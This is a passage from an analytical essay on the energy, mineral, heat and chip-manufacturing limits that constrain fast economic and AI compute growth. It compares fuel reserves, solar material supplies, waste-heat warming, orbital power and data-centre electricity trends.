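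| Oil, recoverable | 36 billion barrels | 1,500 billion barrels | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Natural gas, recoverable | 4.3 trillion m³ | 790 trillion m³ | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Coal, proved reserves | 9 billion tonnes | 1,055 billion tonnes | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Coal, all recoverable | 9 billion tonnes | 10,000 billion tonnes | 9.6 | 6.6 |

Nachtrieb and Smith use a figure for oil four times as large, 6,160 billion barrels, which includes deposits that no one could extract profitably today. The extra oil adds only two doublings.

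Binder reaches a similar limit for oil by a different method. He estimates that making the existing capital stock of buildings and equipment took about 500 billion barrels. Doubling that stock while running the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding it five-fold would take more oil than remains. His estimate is probably pessimistic for an economy built to grow, which wouldn't need to copy today's houses and shops. He also writes that neither oil nor gas could support more than about twice the current capital stock, but his figures for gas imply eight to ten times.

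Oil would become expensive before it ran out. New onshore wells in the Middle East break even at $27 a barrel, American shale at $55 and Arctic fields at $90. Coal is similar, since a miner in a Wyoming surface mine produces 12 times as much per hour as one in an Appalachian underground mine. Electric motors can replace most uses of oil, and electric heat can replace gas, but running everything on solar power and batteries would slow growth.

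The warming caused by carbon dioxide is a reason to stop burning fossil fuels well before they run out. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45 °C. Burning the remaining oil in the table would add roughly 0.3 °C, the gas 0.7 °C and the proved coal reserves 0.8 °C. Burning all the recoverable coal would add nearly 8 °C if warming stayed proportional.

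A short burst of fossil-fuelled growth would do less damage than those totals suggest. Fossil fuels now emit about 38 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year. If their use doubled every year for three years, they would emit about 380 billion tonnes over that time, as much as ten years at today's rate, and warm the planet by 0.17 °C. But the economy would then be emitting 300 billion tonnes a year, adding 0.14 °C annually. Using fossil fuels to build the first solar farms could be defensible on climate grounds only if the economy then switched to solar quickly.

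Ordinary reactors wouldn't add many doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith put uranium resources at 10.7 million tonnes, which used in them would equal about nine years of world energy supply. Breeder reactors could get some 60 times as much energy from that uranium. Seawater holds enough fusion fuel for more than thirty doublings, though the heat released would exceed what the Earth could tolerate long before the fuel ran out. No one has built a fusion power plant.

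### Minerals for solar power

Solar panels don't use fuel, but each new panel needs metal. Reserves are the part of a mineral deposit that mining companies could extract profitably today. They grow when prices rise or geologists find more, so they are a weaker limit than land.

The first row of the table is for today's silicon panels. The other rows are for the thin-film design with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, assuming the power system gets the entire reserve.

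| Mineral | Reserves, million tonnes | Power they could support | Doublings from 18 TW | Substitute | Cost of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 0.64 | 9 TW | none | copper contacts | extra factory steps |
| Caesium | at most 0.19 | 61 TW | 1.8 | perovskites without caesium | probably a shorter life |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 69 TW | 1.9 | iodine from seawater | about two more days of energy payback |
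| Tin | 6.0 | 480 TW | 4.8 | one lead-based layer, titanium oxide contacts | about a quarter more film |
| Nickel | 140 | 540 TW | 4.9 | seabed nickel or another battery | new mines at 4–6 km depth, or more energy per battery |
| Copper | 980 | 1,100 TW | 5.9 | aluminium | bulkier cables and motors |

Silver would run short first. Panel makers print thin silver lines on each cell to collect the current, using about 9 milligrams per watt of capacity. In 2025 they used about 6,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter of what the world's mines produced. If panel output doubled every year and each cell used as much silver as now, the industry would need as much as all those mines produced within two years. But silver is unlikely to be a lasting limit, because copper can replace it. The Chinese company Aiko already sells panels with copper contacts, though these take extra steps to make because copper oxidises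 and can damage the silicon if it spreads into the cell.

Iodine and caesium would both run short before 100 TW, after about two doublings. Mines now produce roughly 33,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so producing the 9 million tonnes needed for 100 TW would take more than 270 years at that rate. The oceans hold around 90 billion tonnes, but one gram is spread through about 17 tonnes of seawater. Each watt of solar power needs 0.09 grams, the amount in 1.5 tonnes of seawater. Pumping that much water up 10 metres takes 0.15 megajoules, which one watt of solar power generates in 1.7 days. Capturing the iodine would take additional energy, but seaweed and some underground brines concentrate iodine naturally.

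Tin is part of the film's lower perovskite layer. A design without that layer might convert 20% of sunlight instead of 25%. It would need a quarter more film for the same output, which would add about half a day to the payback time.

Aluminium is an unusually good substitute for copper. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, so the two wires take almost the same energy to make. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large as those with copper windings. Without any substitution, covering all land with the thin-film system would take 5,300 million tonnes of copper, close to the 5,000 to 6,000 million tonnes that geologists expect to exist in mineable deposits, including undiscovered ones.

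### Falling ore grades

Companies usually mine their best deposits first, so the ore grade, or share of metal in the rock, tends to fall over time. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal. It doesn't raise the energy needed for smelting, because mines first concentrate the ore to a standard quality, such as about 30% copper. In a 2015 study, Florian Fizaine and Victor Court found that halving the grade raised the total energy per tonne of metal by about half across 34 metals.

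Copper ore contained around 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder combined records of grades and deposit sizes to estimate how mining effort would rise as the economy grew.

| Size of the economy | Grade of new copper ore | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Below about 0.1% copper, the energy needed to extract the metal may rise suddenly. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in 1976 that most of the copper in poorer rock sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, rather than in separate mineral grains that a mill can pick out. Extracting it would mean breaking down the rock chemically, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such threshold. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, and the best iron ores are only about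 twice as rich as the worst.

Even so, falling ore grades would hardly slow growth. Binder estimates that they would lower a growth rate of 79% a year by about two percentage points over the first several doublings, because mining is a small part of the cost of machines. In the thin-film design, tripling the energy needed for copper would add less than a day to the payback time.

Supplies of some minor metals are harder to expand. Dysprosium helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, but ores always contain it alongside other rare earths. To get ten times as much dysprosium, an economy might have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the mass it needed and discard the rest. Motors with weaker magnets would avoid this but would be heavier.

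### Heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) explains that fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that was stored underground, so they add to the heat the Earth receives from the Sun. The Earth has to warm slightly to radiate the extra heat into space.

To a first approximation, the planet absorbs 240 watts per square metre of sunlight and has an average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C). Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, *F* watts per square metre of extra heat causes warming of

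(288/4) × (*F*/240) = 0.3 × *F* degrees.

Melting ice and extra water vapour amplify the warming. Standard climate estimates imply about 0.75 °C of long-run warming per watt per square metre, and Cowern and Ahn use figures that imply 1.0 to 1.3 °C. The table uses a range of 0.75 to 1.3 °C.

| Added heat | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
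| 18 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03–0.05 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 | 0.06 °C | 0.15–0.26 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 | 0.6 °C | 1.5–2.6 °C |
| 6,000 TW | 12 | 3.5 °C | 9–16 °C |

The last row is very rough, because feedbacks would not stay constant over such a large change. The figures also show eventual warming, and oceans take decades to warm fully, so an economy that doubled every few weeks could pass 1,000 TW long before the full warming occurred. Heat therefore limits sustained energy use more than it limits a brief peak.

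Nuclear power reaches the heat limit sooner than you would expect from its electricity output, because a reactor releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. Reactors supplying 100 TW of electricity would add 300 TW of heat and eventually warm the world by roughly 0.4 to 0.8 °C.

UC San Diego reports Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use kept rising tenfold each century, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years, after a little over 13 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith use the same threshold, but warming would become unacceptable well before the oceans boiled. By the table's estimates, 1,000 TW of added heat, fewer than six doublings from today, could warm the world more than all past emissions have.

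Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are usually darker than the ground and reflect less light into space. Cowern and Ahn give the extra heat as

(*a* ground − *a* panel) × sunlight × area,

where *a*, the albedo, is the share of light that a surface reflects. Supplying 100 TW at 40 watts per square metre takes 2.5 million square kilometres, on which about 500 TW of sunlight falls. If the ground reflected 30% of that light and panels reflected none, the panels would add 150 TW of heat, half as much as the reactors.

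Real solar farms darken the ground much less. *Small reduction in land surface albedo due to solar panel expansion worldwide* used satellite data and found a median fall in albedo of only 0.013, which would add 6 TW instead of 150. The measurements covered whole farms, including the gaps between rows, and many farms stood on ground darker than desert sand. A continuous film over bright sand would add closer to 150 TW.

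Designers could reduce the effect. Cowern and Ahn suggest putting a mirror behind the cells to send back infrared light that the cells can't use, and calculate that this could even cool the planet. They also propose whitening other ground, which they say would require an area about a tenth that of the panels. Their own formula implies closer to half, because even very white ground reflects only about 50 to 70 percentage points more of the light than ordinary ground.

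Climate models suggest that the location of the panels matters too. *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy*, by Lu and Smith, describes simulations of solar farms covering parts of the Sahara. Covering 20% of it, enough for about 70 TW at 40 watts per square metre, warmed the desert by 1.5 °C and the world by 0.16 °C. Covering 50% warmed the world by 0.39 °C. Rain increased over the Sahara as the hot surface drew in moist air, but the Amazon lost about as much rain as the desert gained. The abstract of the underlying study, *Impacts of Large-Scale Sahara Solar Farms on Global Climate and Vegetation Cover*, also reports damage to forests and loss of Arctic sea ice.

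These simulations assume much more darkening than satellites have measured at real farms, which overstates the warming. But they also leave out the heat from using the electricity, because they treat the light that panels convert as if it had gone back into space. At 70 TW, that heat could add another 0.1 to 0.2 °C. Droughts thousands of kilometres away might still lead governments to restrict desert solar farms long before average warming became the main concern.

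### Power from space

A solar panel in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time, with no clouds or dust. At 25% efficiency, it could generate about 340 watts per square metre, more than eight times as much as the film delivers on the ground. Satellites could beam this power to Earth as microwaves or infrared light, or use it in orbit.

Beaming power down from orbit would save land but worsen the heat problem, because it brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the Earth. The technology is also at an early stage. In 2023 a Caltech satellite transmitted power wirelessly between its own components and sent a detectable signal to a roof in Pasadena. In late 2025 the American start-up Overview Energy beamed power from a moving aeroplane to receivers on the ground, about 5 km below. Neither test delivered a useful amount of electricity from orbit.

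Using the power in orbit avoids the heat limit, since satellites radiate their waste heat straight into space. This suits computing, because data weighs nothing to send home, but it doesn't help a steel mill on the ground. Several companies have started:

- Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60 kg satellite with one Nvidia AI chip in November 2025.
- Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027.
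- SpaceX asked the US communications regulator in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.
- Blue Origin, the rocket company where Smith works, applied two months later for more than 50,000.

Such applications reserve radio frequencies and orbits. They don't show that a company can build or pay for the satellites.

Launch mass is the main obstacle. SpaceX said in February 2026 that a tonne of satellite could support 100 kW of computing, or 10 grams per watt. Starcloud's chip draws at most 700 watts, so its test satellite weighed at least 85 grams per watt. At 10 grams per watt, putting 18 TW in orbit would take 180 million tonnes, whereas the world's rockets launched roughly 3,000 tonnes in 2025. Even the million tonnes a year that SpaceX talks about would add 100 GW a year, about a third of the yearly growth in world energy supply.

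Launching satellites also takes energy. SpaceX's Starship burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane per flight, or 550 megajoules per kilogram of cargo if it carries 100 tonnes. A satellite weighing 10 grams per watt would need about two months to generate as much energy as its launch fuel contained, so orbital power launched from Earth could double no faster than about every six weeks. That is slower than the thin-film system on the ground but fast enough for an economy that doubled every year. Factories on the Moon could avoid most of the launch energy, but they would first have to make their own parts.

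If space industry became possible, the Sun's total output would allow about 44 doublings from today's energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that further growth would depend on reaching other stars, and that nothing can travel faster than light. If power came from stars spread evenly through space, an economy growing at a rate *g* would have to expand its radius at a rate of *g*/3. At one doubling a year, it would have to expand faster than light once its radius passed 4.3 light-years, roughly the distance to the nearest star.

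## Whether power could grow as fast as compute

AI computing power, or compute, has grown faster than the world's energy supply. The leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025, while world electricity generation grew by about 3% a year. Developers achieved this partly with more efficient chips but mostly by using more electricity, which they could do because AI used hardly any of the world's supply.

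### Power and efficiency

Let *C* be the number of operations a group of computers performs each second, *P* the power they draw in watts, and *η* the number of operations they perform per joule. Then *C* = *P* × *η*, and the continuous growth rates add up:

*g*(compute) = *g*(power) + *g*(efficiency).

Yearly multiples multiply instead. If power doubles and efficiency rises by 40%, compute grows 2.8-fold.

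Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Computing performance grew 2.5-fold a year and performance per watt 1.34-fold. Power doubled every 13 months, which is 1.9-fold a year (rounded to 2.0 in the paper). About 70% of the growth in compute therefore came from using more power.

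Epoch AI's newer measurements show a similar split. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI also estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The table converts these figures to yearly multiples, with an asterisk on those calculated from the other two in the row.

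| | Compute | Power | Compute per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.4* |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 1.8* | 1.4 |

Quarterly sales measure additions to compute capacity, but if additions grow at a steady rate, total capacity eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year.

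Operations per second don't measure useful work exactly. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, according to Epoch AI's index. The electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. AI's electricity use still rose, because more people use AI and because video generation and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

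### How much electricity AI uses

The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh of that, according to Our World in Data, which draws on the same estimates. Their consumption grew by 50%, so consumption by other data centres grew by only about 6%.

Estimates based on chip sales are higher than the IEA's. Epoch AI multiplied the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. Running every chip sold by the end of 2025 at full power would take about 30 GW, or 263 TWh over a year. But many of those chips arrived late in the year. If power needs grew 1.8-fold during 2025, the average need that year was about 23 GW, or 200 TWh. The IEA's figure is 78% of that, which is reasonable because some chips were still waiting for installation and few run at full power all the time.

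The growth rate is less certain. Gartner, a market research firm, expects AI servers' electricity use to rise from 95 TWh in 2025 to 175 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That 84% growth is close to the 80% implied by chip sales but well above the 50% that the IEA found for 2025.

### The doublings that remain

The world's power stations generated 32,202 TWh in 2025, 66 times what data centres used. Data centres could therefore double their consumption about six times before using all of that electricity. AI-focused data centres alone could double theirs 7.7 times.

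| Electricity use | Growth a year | Doublings left | Years left, generation fixed | Years left, generation growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 17% | 6.1 | 27 | 33 |
| AI-focused data centres | 50% | 7.7 | 13 | 14 |
| AI-focused data centres | 80% | 7.7 | 9 | 10 |

The time in the top row is too long if AI-focused data centres keep growing at 50% a year, because they would soon make up most of the total and raise its growth rate. Growth in world electricity generation adds little time in the lower rows. Growing at 80% a year, data centres would use up a decade of growth in the world's power supply within about six months.

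Other users would be affected much earlier. World generation rose by about 940 TWh in 2025, and data centres took only 70 TWh of the increase. If AI-focused data centres kept growing by 50% a year while generation grew by 3%, they would take the whole yearly increase in 2033. At 80%, they would do so in 2030. After that, they could keep growing at the same pace only if generation grew faster or other users gave up electricity. Some cryptocurrency miners have already converted their sites to AI, but homes and hospitals can't give up their electricity in the same way.

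AI's share of electricity would reach its limit sooner in an automated economy, because robots, mines and smelters would need most of the power. After that, compute could grow faster than electricity only by becoming more energy-efficient. The next table shows how fast compute could then double, using Binder's growth rates for an automated economy.

| Growth of electricity supply | Compute doubles, chips improving 40% a year | Compute doubles, no further improvement |
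|---|---|---|
| 3% a year, as in 2025 | 1.9 years | 23 years |
| 40%, solar power and batteries | 11 months | 1.7 years |
| 59%, mostly fossil fuels | 9 months | 1.2 years |

Compute now doubles about every nine months. A power supply that doubled every 1.2 years could support that pace but no faster, and only while chips kept improving. Binder's rates assume that production methods stay fixed, so adding chip improvements to them assumes progress in one industry and none elsewhere.

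### How efficient chips could become

The most efficient chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, which doubles their efficiency roughly every two years. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated how energy-efficient the present kind of silicon chip could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to leaking current. Their central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in 16 years. The estimate is rough, but even a tenfold error would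 move the date by only about seven years.

Physics allows chips to become much more efficient than they are now. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. An H100 uses about 250 million times that much energy per operation, but each operation involves erasing many bits. If it erases a thousand, chips could become about 250,000 times more efficient, which is 18 doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle improve efficiency further, but no one has built a useful reversible AI chip.

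Data centres can also waste less power outside their chips. The chips take about 40% of a site's electricity, so eliminating every other use would give at most a one-time 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. There is also little room left to shrink number formats. Developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and 8-bit ones, and some now use 4 bits, which leaves at most two more halvings.

AI researchers might find the remaining efficiency improvements much faster than human engineers found earlier ones. Compute would then grow faster for a few years, but it would reach the same efficiency limit sooner, and further growth would depend on new power plants.

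### Whether power is holding AI back now

Gartner's Linglan Wang told Tom's Hardware that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability". Pilz and colleagues also expected power to become the main constraint. If the trend they found continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial site uses. However, developers could spread a training run across several locations.

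So far the largest sites have kept to that trend. It starts from the 300 MW that the Colossus data centre in Memphis needed in March 2025, and implies that the largest site would need about 950 MW in November 2026 and 2.8 GW in spring 2028. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 1,037 MW of computing equipment in operation at a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW at a Wisconsin site in 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. A lack of power may still have delayed many smaller projects, because developers of the largest sites can outbid almost anyone for turbines and grid connections.

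Data centre operators can afford to pay more for electricity because it costs much less than chips. The hardware in Colossus was worth about $7 billion, or $1.4 billion a year if it lasts five years. At Ember's estimate of $76 per megawatt-hour for solar power with storage, electricity to run the site at full power would cost $200 million a year. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost of hardware and power by only an eighth. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) concludes from the same comparison that supply will probably keep up with demand in the United States. He adds that the existing grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, but notes that they would already do this if it were easy.

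A company that can pay for power may still not get it on time. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Companies can bypass the grid with on-site gas generators, but the IEA calculates that a data centre needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to run reliably on them. Because turbines are in short supply, the IEA also doubts that this is always faster than waiting for a grid connection. Power can therefore severely constrain any one company for a few years, even though it is a small part of the cost.

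The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks much of the expected demand will never appear. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Investors built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. He warns of another overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars, because AI is rapidly becoming more efficient and no one knows how much of it customers will buy.

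Some of Lovins's evidence is out of date. He cites an estimate that AI would account for 11% of data-centre electricity in 2025, but the IEA's newer figures put the share used by AI-focused data centres at 32%. The two definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a threefold gap. His argument about forecasts built from connection requests is stronger, since most requests never lead to a finished project. The risk of building too many power plants would also be smaller in an automated economy, where a steel mill could use the electricity that a data centre didn't need.

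The IEA's forecast is closer to Lovins's view than to a continuation of recent growth. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, to about 465 TWh. If their use grew by 80% a year, it would reach about 2,900 TWh in 2030, six times as much. Equipment shortages and the cost of building are both reasons to expect slower growth. Spending on AI data centres and equipment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to increase such spending by 75% in 2026. If total spending rose at that rate every year until 2030, it would exceed $9 trillion, roughly 8% of today's world output. In an ordinary economy, investors could stop funding this growth before chips or power ran out.

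### Chip factories and power plants

An automated economy would have far more to invest, so build times would matter more. The table's last column uses the same formula as for transformer factories, 2^*L* − 1, where *L* is the build time in years. The build time for data centres comes from Epoch AI (2025). The build time for chip factories is a rounded industry estimate and includes the months needed to reach full output.

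| Facility | Time to build today | Construction needed for yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip factory | 3–4 years | 7–15 times operating capacity |
| Data centre, about 1 GW | up to 2 years | up to 3 times |
| Gas plant | 1–3 years | 1–7 times |
| Solar farm | 6–18 months | 0.4–1.8 times |

Robots would help most with solar farms and data centres, where much of the work is repetitive assembly. They could install solar panels day and night, which could cut the job to weeks once the parts were on site. Human crews took about four months to fit out an existing building for the Colossus data centre. Epoch AI's construction timelines normally allow 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, for installing racks and connecting networks. Robots working around the clock might need a third of that, though this is a guess.

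A gas plant would gain less, because robots on the site can't speed up the casting of turbine blades elsewhere.

Chip factories would probably be the hardest to speed up. Robots could build the factory and its clean rooms in perhaps half the usual time. But an advanced chip takes about three months to go through more than a thousand steps, so engineers who change an early step may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. AI systems could test many changes at once and learn more from each batch, but they couldn't make the wafers move much faster. The factory also needs lithography machines from ASML, which sells only about 50 of its most advanced models a year. Each one contains mirrors that Zeiss, ASML's German supplier, takes many months to polish.

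Chips are likely to limit compute before power does in the first years of an automated economy. AI-focused data centres use only 0.5% of the world's electricity, so they could grow many times over by taking power from other uses. Chipmakers have no comparable reserve, because AI already uses nearly all high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor) and most of the factory capacity for packaging that memory with processors. According to Epoch AI, memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025, not the supply of processors. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

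After several doublings, power would probably limit growth more than chip-making would. Investors could start many chip factories at once, as Binder argues, because the industry is so small. Expanding the power supply that way would cost more because it requires far more equipment and because solar farms, if they were like today's, would take 19 months to generate the energy used to build them.

The order could reverse if replacing a worker takes much more compute than Binder assumes, because chips would then be a large industry. Falling back on older chip designs would soon turn the chip shortage into a power shortage. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips five years behind use more than five times as much electricity for the same work.
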